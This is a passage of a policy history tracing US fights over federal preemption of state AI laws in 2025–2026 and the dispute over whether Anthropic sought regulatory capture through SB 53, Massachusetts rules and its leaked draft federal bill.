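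A second letter that month came from 77 groups led by the children's advocacy organisation Common Sense Media (2025), with Fairplay, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047. They wrote mainly about children, citing sexualised AI companions and social media algorithms, but also mentioned whistleblower protections, a standard demand of the safety camp.

In June, more than 50 civil-rights organisations wrote separately to ask senators to remove the freeze, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights led the group, which included the NAACP and Color of Change. They argued that the freeze would "extinguish" the states' efforts on problems such as algorithmic discrimination.

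Encode also helped to organise a letter from state legislators in all 50 states, as did Common Sense Media and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that works on AI safety. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota led the signatories. The legislators objected that the freeze would "cut short democratic discussion" and prevent them from responding to new problems.

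The two camps came closest to acting together on 30 June, the day before the vote, when more than 130 organisations issued a joint letter. The signatories included the NAACP and the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. Data & Society also signed; its director, Janet Haven, had told senators in 2023 that hypothetical threats should not distract them. But the joint letter was mostly about children, artists and consumers, and many of the signatories were child-safety organisations.

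The two camps therefore worked together only in part, signing some of the same letters while the civil-rights groups also made their own case. Child-safety groups supplied much of the common language. Signing a letter against a bill also requires little agreement. After the vote, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said in an interview excerpted in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium’s defeat may signal a new political era* that "it's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want" but harder to say "what is it that we do want".

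AI Now, Encode and TechEquity, which sponsored California's 2025 discrimination bill, all signed a follow-up letter to congressional leaders. They asked for audits, testing before and after release, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. They also wanted people to get an explanation and a human review when AI makes an important decision about them. Arnold and Toner had recommended a similar common programme a year earlier, when the ethics and safety camps were still attacking each other.

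### The concessions and the vote

Republicans had put the moratorium in a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority if its contents are sufficiently connected to the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal grants for broadband networks. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republicans thought their states already had valuable AI laws and feared losing the popular grants.

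As concessions, Cruz called the moratorium a "temporary pause", added exceptions for laws of general application, and limited it to states that accepted new broadband money. In the last days, he and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to halve its length from ten years to five. Their text listed exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. Blackburn represents Nashville's musicians, and Tennessee has a law against copying an artist's voice with AI.

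The exceptions protected a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, according to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025). The 130 groups pointed out that laws written to restrain AI burden it on purpose. A state that banned sexual chatbots for children, for example, might have had to prove in court that the ban did not burden chatbots too much. The Center for Democracy and Technology also objected to the compromise, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

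Blackburn asked Cruz to remove the condition, and when he refused she abandoned the deal. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who was voting against every amendment on principle, cast the only vote against it.

### Why the vote was 99 to 1

The contest was close until the end, although the result looks like near-total rejection. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and Democrats were uniformly opposed to the moratorium, so an amendment to remove it started with 47 votes. It needed four Republicans to pass, because three would only have produced a tie, and a tied amendment fails. When Blackburn backed out, a reporter counted three likely Republican opponents of the moratorium, and Cruz said "the night is young" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2025, *AI Moratorium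 Stripped From BBB*).

Once Cruz had lost his majority, his supporters had no reason to go on record in favour of an unpopular measure, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Mowshowitz quotes Neil Chilson of the Koch-funded Abundance Institute, who called the vote a procedural, face-saving step that hid a narrow margin. Chilson wanted preemption and had an interest in making the defeat look small, but the arithmetic supports his account.

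Only Republicans could change the outcome, and other Republicans were best placed to persuade them. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders on 27 June to oppose the moratorium, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had also objected, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. Both groups were defending their own powers. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, opposed the moratorium too. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's programme to denounce an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). He also texted President Trump and advised him to stay neutral. The officials lobbying for the moratorium included David Sacks, the White House adviser who later accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.

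Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) observed that Trump never took a specific public position on the moratorium. He wanted the tax bill on his desk by 4 July and accepted it without the moratorium. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, suggested in Maxwell School's *Zhang Weighs in on the AI Moratorium Defeat* that the administration may have given up the moratorium to meet that deadline.

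Child-safety groups have the clearest link to what happened in the final hours. Zweifel-Keegan thought that the letter of 30 June appeared to have sparked Blackburn's reversal. If so, a coalition that included both camps affected the result, but with an argument about children that was not specific to either camp. Mowshowitz, who worries mainly about catastrophe, wrote that the winning opposition "did not appear to be driven" by such fears and that hardly anyone voiced them. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican in the House, came closer than most to doing so when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

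Child-safety campaigning and Republican opposition to large technology companies therefore explain the moratorium's defeat better than reconciliation between the ethics and safety camps does. But the episode removes one excuse for their quarrel, because the camps cooperated without either giving up its view of which danger was greater. The moratorium's supporters had little need to exploit the quarrel, since their arguments about China and a patchwork of state rules applied to laws addressing either camp's concerns.

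### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025, Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Demand Progress replied with a letter from more than 250 organisations. *250+ Orgs to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2025) lists parents' groups, unions, artists, environmentalists and teachers among them. UnHerd (2025) also named Bannon, Senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, and Governors Ron DeSantis and Gavin Newsom as opponents. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the year before but had since signed SB 53, so he had his own frontier safety law to defend.

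The attempt had failed by 3 December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to an alliance of child-safety groups, populists such as Bannon, AI safety advocates and left-wing politicians. It says these groups agreed on one thing, that Congress should not block state rules without a strong federal alternative.

Trump had meanwhile threatened to sue states that passed AI laws and to cut some of their federal funding. In a letter, House members opposed both the moratorium and his planned executive order, citing a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security (Matsui, 2025). Transformer reported that Trump signed the order in the second week of December.

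An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress has to override the law, or a court has to strike it down. But the president can put pressure on states to drop a law by threatening to sue them or withhold money, and this works against discrimination laws as well as safety laws. The order offered neither the ethics camp nor the safety camp a federal rule in return.

### The White House framework of March 2026

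By early 2026 some supporters of preemption were presenting it as a first step towards federal rules. In January, Americans for Prosperity (2026), the Abundance Institute and others asked Congress for "temporary" preemption while it worked out a lasting national approach.

The White House published its own four-page framework for Congress on 20 March. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but keep laws of general application, such as those on negligence, fraud and discrimination. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* concludes that this would override state laws that make frontier developers report on safety or pay for catastrophes, as well as Colorado's law, because it deals specifically with high-risk AI systems. States also could not penalise a developer when somebody else used its model to break the law.

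The phrase "undue burden" comes from a constitutional test in which courts weigh the burden on trade between states against the benefits of a local law. The framework left out the benefits, so a court would have considered how much a law hampered AI but not how many people it protected.

It was also unclear which laws counted as general. For example, a state law requiring employers to check hiring software for racial bias is based on a ban on discrimination that applies to everyone, but the requirement applies only to software. Just Security expected companies to argue in court that such a law was specific to AI and therefore invalid.

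According to the same article, companies tell legislators that no new law is necessary because general law already covers AI, but when somebody sues them under the general law, they argue that it doesn't apply. In cases about chatbots and suicide, developers have argued that a chatbot is a service, which product liability law does not cover, and that they owe its users no duty of care. The California Chamber of Commerce's defence of existing law is therefore weaker when applied to a software company, which can deny being anyone's employer, than when applied to the employer itself.

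The framework offered something only to child-safety advocates. It would have made developers check users' ages and limit sexualised content aimed at minors. The ethics and safety camps would both have lost state laws and gained nothing in return, because the framework contained no rule on discrimination in jobs, loans or housing and did not require safety tests of frontier models before release.

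### The Great American AI Act

The next proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had opposed the moratorium. They published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years but leave laws on use and deployment in place, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

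In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety framework. They would have to explain how they judged whether a model posed a catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. They would also have to describe how they protect unreleased weights and handle models that evade oversight inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

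The draft offered the safety camp a national version of its state laws. The ethics camp would keep most rules on how employers, landlords and banks use AI but lose some rules on developers. These included part of a state law on watermarking and California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, something ethics researchers had long wanted.

Development and use are hard to separate. A court might have upheld Colorado's duties on businesses that use high-risk systems but not its duties on developers. Just Security had raised the same difficulty about a state that requires a bias audit of training data before release, because the audit takes place during development but protects people when the system is used. The European developers who wanted discrimination off their list of compulsory risks had relied on a similar division.

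### Talks with Blackburn

The White House was also negotiating with Blackburn, who had brought down the moratorium a year earlier. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* reported in June 2026 that the package would combine preemption with three measures she supported: the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act against unauthorised digital copies of people, and age verification. Her spokesperson said the preemption would not be "blanket", but the negotiators had not settled the text.

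The offer addressed the objections that had ended the previous attempt. Blackburn had said in 2025 that states should keep their powers until Congress passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act, and now she might get that law. If child-safety groups had accepted, the ethics and safety camps would both have lost the allies who had helped them most in 2025. The package included nothing specific for people judged by biased software or people worried about losing control of AI.

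The table compares the proposals, including three federal bills that members of Congress had put forward by December 2026.

| Proposal | State frontier safety laws | State laws on AI discrimination | State child-safety and deepfake laws | New federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025, ten years | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked if specific to AI | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025, five years, in states taking new broadband money | Blocked | Blocked | Spared only if not an undue or disproportionate burden on AI | None |
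| Executive order, December 2025 | Not overridden by the order itself | Not overridden by the order itself | Not overridden by the order itself | No new legislation |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Removed | AI-specific laws removed, general law spared | General law spared | Child safety only |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026, three years | Replaced by a federal version | Laws on use spared, laws on development removed | Laws on use spared, part of a watermarking law removed | Safety duties for the largest frontier developers |
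| White House–Blackburn talks, June 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Child safety, digital copies of people, age checks |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, December 2026 | Stronger laws spared | Stronger laws spared | Stronger laws spared | A regulator, model evaluations and power to block models |

### How the groups answered a one-sided offer

The Great American AI Act offered a deal that helped the safety camp more than anyone else, but several of the camp's organisations had refused before they saw the text. In a letter of 21 May, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and nearly 50 other groups urged Trahan to leave the talks and reject any deal that overrode state law. The Future of Life Institute and Encode signed alongside the American Association of People with Disabilities, the women's legal group Equal Rights Advocates and the National Employment Law Project. The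 letter's examples were again mostly about children and deepfakes.

When the draft came out, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group was already running advertisements against it in Trahan's state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, his group's main concerns. He still opposed preemption, partly because state laws did "far more" for child safety and consumer protection.

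The safety groups' refusal is better evidence of solidarity than the letters of 2025, because they had something to gain by accepting. But it doesn't prove they were acting for the ethics camp. They also thought the federal safety rules were too weak, and three years is a long time to stop states from writing stronger ones. Someone who cared only about catastrophes could have refused for the same reasons.

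Demand Progress sent congressional leaders another letter, from more than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU, Common Cause and Public Citizen. Demand Progress said the bill would "effectively kill" state AI safeguards. That was an exaggeration, since the draft made an exception for laws on the use of AI, though courts might have read the exception narrowly. The exception covered much of what the ethics camp wanted from the states, but it did not satisfy these groups.

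No proposal in the table offered the ethics camp a strong federal law on algorithmic discrimination in exchange for ending state frontier laws, so it is unknown whether civil-rights groups would have rejected that trade. Supporters of preemption made offers to child-safety advocates and the safety camp, but left discrimination to existing law or the states.

The difference was visible again in September 2026, when senators were drafting their own AI bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the bill would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter asking senators for binding safety standards written by the government, independent evaluations and a federal floor that states could exceed. The 20 signatories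 included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause. No large civil-rights group signed, and the letter did not mention discrimination. Its defence of state powers would protect Colorado's law as well as California's, but almost all the measures it asked Congress to adopt were ones the safety camp wanted.

### The super PACs and the midterms

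Supporters of preemption also used super PACs to try to change who sat in Congress. These campaign groups can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the network's main donors. A rival network, Public First, had significant backing from Anthropic and wanted stronger safeguards.

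Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier safety law. In the June 2026 Democratic congressional primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation in his place. Bores said the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept.

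Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future backed mostly candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won without its support, so its number of winners is weak evidence of its influence.

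Its largest expenditure in a competitive race was the $4.8 million that two of its super PACs spent on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. AI super PACs on both sides had spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

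That was a generous reading, because Republicans did badly in general and both networks had backed some of them. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, stresses voters' anger about data centres. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Someone who votes against a data centre because of noise or electricity bills may have no view on tests for frontier models or audits of hiring software. The election did show that a well-funded campaign could not make preemption popular.

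### The federal bills in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models or overridden any state AI law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, Blumenthal and Hawley, who had proposed licences in 2023, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their current AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In October, a draft bill from Anthropic leaked. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it weaker than Trahan's bill.

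*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, her partner on the June draft, has not formally joined it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime, requiring approval before the release of an advanced model. Altman supported this kind of regime in 2023 and later called it disastrous. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

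The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim considers its biggest problem.

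None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan's June draft included three years of preemption, but she had dropped it by December. The safety and civil-society groups that refused her first offer deserve some credit, as do the voters who gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027.

All three proposals are about frontier models. If one passes, the safety camp will have a federal law, but job applicants ranked last by a program will still have to rely on state law and general civil-rights law.

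## Anthropic and the charge of regulatory capture, 2025–2026

The White House accused Anthropic of wanting too much regulation a year before safety advocates attacked the company's draft bill as too weak. On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Two weeks earlier, Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53, a frontier safety law that Anthropic supported.

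### The speech that Sacks was answering

Sacks was replying to a speech that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had given at a conference in Berkeley and just published. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that they are creatures. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was deeply afraid, partly because AI systems were starting to write some of the code for their successors.

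The speech was about fear, but its policy requests were mild. Clark wanted the public to make AI companies disclose information about whatever made people anxious, such as jobs, mental health, child safety and misaligned systems. He told an audience worried about catastrophe to spend less time arguing about bioweapons and more time listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He did not ask for licensing or anything else that would keep competitors out. His remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" fits Sacks's charge better. In context, he was arguing that disclosure rules should be ready before a crisis came, but an opponent could easily take the remark as a plan to exploit one.

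Sacks combined two complaints from 2023, one about fearmongering and the other about rules that protect incumbents from competition. But he did not want the ethics camp's rules, which the moratorium he had lobbied for would also have blocked. His accusation did not change any legal text, since SB 53 was already law and remained law.

### Amodei's answer

Anthropic's chief executive replied a week later, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that harming them would make no sense. SB 53 exempted companies with yearly revenue below $500 million from its main duties, and Anthropic had "proposed an early version" of that exemption. Amodei would have preferred one federal standard, but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.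 Anthropic had opposed the moratorium because it offered no federal alternative.

The point about customers is only a partial reply to Sacks, and the exemption is a stronger one. Start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models are its customers, but a regulatory moat would keep out the ones that train their own frontier models and compete with it.

Amodei spent much of the statement trying to reassure the administration. He mentioned a $200 million defence agreement and praised Trump's AI plan. He also denied that Anthropic's models were unusually biased, in response to Sacks's accusation that the company was making "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Amodei used "bias" to mean political slant in a chatbot's answers and did not discuss discrimination.

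Sacks's claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the states' activity is hard to believe. States were passing AI laws on many subjects besides frontier models, and even SB 53 did not depend on Anthropic alone. The state Senate had passed it 37 to 0 before Anthropic endorsed it in September, and its sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, a safety group. The supporters listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) include unions, child-safety groups, Oakland Privacy and the political arm of TechEquity, which sponsored a bill on discrimination the same year.

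### What SB 53 costs and whom it exempts

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties. The table compares the duties of the two groups under the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces.

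| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write one, publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Report with each new model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | The same, plus summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them |
| Risks from models used inside the company | None | Summary to the state's emergency office, normally every three months |
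| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Civil penalty | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation |

The law defines catastrophic risk much as the later Great American AI Act draft does, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It requires a company to explain in writing how it manages such risks and to follow that explanation, but it doesn't set how safe the company's models must be.

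SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation was small for Anthropic, equal to about 75 minutes of sales at the annualized revenue of $7 billion that Amodei reported. The law's duties also added little cost, because they would "formalize practices" that the company already followed, as Anthropic (2025) wrote in its endorsement. Its support for SB 53 is therefore weak evidence that it was willing to bear costs for the sake of safety.

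Legislators had also reduced the bill's cost to companies to meet opponents' objections. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. These changes were in the 5 September version, and Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September. It said at the time that it would like the law to require more detail about tests and let regulators update the rules.

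The exemption weakens the claim that Anthropic wanted to protect itself from competition by start-ups, because SB 53 puts nearly all of its costs on the largest companies. A start-up with a frontier model has to publish some basic facts, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

The trade groups that opposed the bill objected to the exemption. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wrote that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, because small companies can build dangerous models too. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek and a warning from the experts Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047. Their point about safety is fair, but a law written that way would have been harder on the start-ups that Sacks said he was defending.

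SB 53 could still help Anthropic against its large rivals. A company that already publishes its safety policy loses nothing when the law requires others to do the same, while a rival that disclosed less has to disclose more. Anthropic made a similar point when it praised the "level playing field" and warned that competition might otherwise tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. Anthropic therefore had a commercial interest in the law, but its advantage over Google, OpenAI and Microsoft was probably small because they had similar policies.

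### The Massachusetts proposal

Massachusetts is a harder test of Anthropic's motives, because its rules would cost developers more and Anthropic's main rivals opposed them. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reports that the state Senate passed a $575 million economic development package that included AI regulations on 24 July 2026. An amendment offered the day before, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require large developers to publish a report on the catastrophic risks of their models and renew it at least every 180 days. Independent evaluators would assess the models at least every 120 days and publish their findings, including any disagreement with the developer. An auditor would check every year whether the developer was obeying the rules.

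Anthropic supported the Massachusetts AI rules, along with Encode and the Secure AI Project, while OpenAI and Google opposed them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI repeated the patchwork argument, warning legislators against "fragmented oversight", but it did propose an alternative with a real check. It said Massachusetts should consider something closer to the Illinois law, which requires one outside audit a year.

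Anthropic would have had to pay for these evaluations like everyone else, so its support is stronger evidence against the charge of regulatory capture than its endorsement of SB 53 was. It might still gain if its models did better in public evaluations than its rivals' models, but a safety law is supposed to reward companies for that. Beale (2026), in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, reported on staff donations to candidates and political committees while the rules were pending. The donations could have earned some goodwill, but on this issue that goodwill would have helped a rule that binds the donors' own employer.

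The rules may never take effect. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the House passed its version of the package without them. Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a common text since 30 July, and the package fails if they don't finish by 5 January 2027.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The company published a framework for such a law the same day. Amodei wanted compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted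 to "lock in its own dominance".

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. If an evaluator found that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and the danger was imminent, the evaluator would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it to Commerce. Commerce would need a federal court order to make the developer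 withhold the model.

The court could block the model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would have to prove this with its own evidence. According to Hashim, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

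The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California's SB 53, where they define the risks that a company has to plan for and write about. A high threshold there only reduces how much planning and writing the company has to do. Anthropic's draft uses the same figures to limit when the government can stop a model. A danger to 40 people would not qualify, nor would a likely danger to thousands that was not yet imminent.

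The draft would also override state laws on frontier developers' public disclosures, outside evaluations and incident reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model. The draft would largely override SB 53 and the New York and Illinois frontier laws, and apparently also the Massachusetts evaluations that Anthropic was supporting at the time. The two texts treat evaluators quite differently.

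| | Massachusetts amendment, July 2026 | Anthropic's federal draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How often evaluators examine models | At least every 120 days, plus a yearly audit of the company | Periodically |
| Who decides which evaluators qualify | The attorney general publishes standards and looks into licences | Evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who pays | The developer, if the state has set up no other source of funds | The developer may pay |
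| Can payment depend on the result? | No | No |

### The safety advocates' objections

Hashim judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July, for two main reasons. The first was that the draft had no standards or licences for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected auditors to compete by offering the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator will tend to choose a lenient one, and an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even when its fee doesn't depend on the verdict. The Massachusetts amendment partly shares this weakness, but under it the attorney general could set standards that disqualify bad evaluators.

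The second was the burden of proof. Nathan Calvin, now at Encode, said the draft had made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of releasing it. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risk.

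Anthropic's draft was also rigid. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year earlier, it had asked for regulators who could update rules as the technology changed, but its own bill did not provide for that. The critics had less reason to single out Anthropic over preemption, because the FRONTIER Act would then have overridden much the same state frontier laws. Hashim also found parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

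Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered in a long post, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and promised to revise the wording to make clearer that states could keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended the role of the courts, because the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse", but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He thought the thresholds should probably be revisited. He added that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some ideas, such as those in Amodei's recent essay on pacing AI development, were too new to put into legal language.

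Cimino had compared the blocking power to how officials handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that courts can sensibly weigh harms against benefits for an ordinary workplace danger, but a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He noted that even under the workplace law, a court can issue a temporary order before hearing the employer. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. That would also make it easier for an administration to punish a company it disliked. Mowshowitz takes this danger seriously, and Anthropic had reason to fear it.

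### Discrimination law and the missing critics

According to Stanciuc, the draft would have left civil-rights and child-safety laws alone. Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination were therefore probably safe. A state law requiring frontier developers to hire outsiders to test their models for racial bias would have been a harder case, because it would have been both a civil-rights law and a law on outside evaluation. Cimino said any ambiguity in the draft favoured the states, which would have helped such a law survive.

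This may explain why the criticism came mostly from the safety camp. Hashim, Calvin and Mowshowitz all work on catastrophic risk, and the other prominent critics were specialists in AI law or auditing. Anthropic's draft did not threaten the laws that civil-rights organisations had defended against the 2025 moratorium, but it contained nothing new for those organisations. The June proposals had a separate economic part, with wage insurance and a larger safety net for people displaced by AI, but the bill had no comparable part on discrimination.

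Anthropic and its critics were arguing about how strong a law on catastrophes should be, not about whether discrimination distracts from catastrophe or the reverse. The quarrel between the ethics and safety camps therefore played almost no part in this episode.

### Two readings of Anthropic's conduct

Sacks and the safety advocates both accused Anthropic of shaping rules to suit itself, but their accusations contradict each other. Sacks thought the company was using fear to get heavy rules that would crush start-ups, while the advocates thought it was using its reputation for safety to get light rules that would protect it from the government. The documents give Sacks little support, because SB 53 spares small developers and the fiercest complaint about the federal draft was that it required too little of large ones.

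The advocates have a better case. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, and the company was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A bill that made officials prove their case to a judge would have helped the company a lot. Hashim saw the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch". But the requirement would have protected OpenAI and Google just as well, so it would not have given Anthropic an advantage over them.

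Hashim's explanation also omits that in 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to remove most of SB 1047's provisions for enforcement before harm occurs. Its reluctance to let officials act early began before its trouble with the Trump administration. Anthropic may sincerely believe that governments would use such powers badly, but that belief is also convenient for a company that sells the models.

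People who think Anthropic accepts burdens that its rivals resist can point to Massachusetts, and to the moratorium, which Microsoft and Meta wanted and Anthropic opposed. They can also point to the political hostility Anthropic has faced, which a company interested only in its own convenience would probably have avoided by keeping quiet. Semafor's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC* reported in December 2025 that the administration thought the company was holding the US back in its race with China. Sacks was still attacking it in August 2026, when he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

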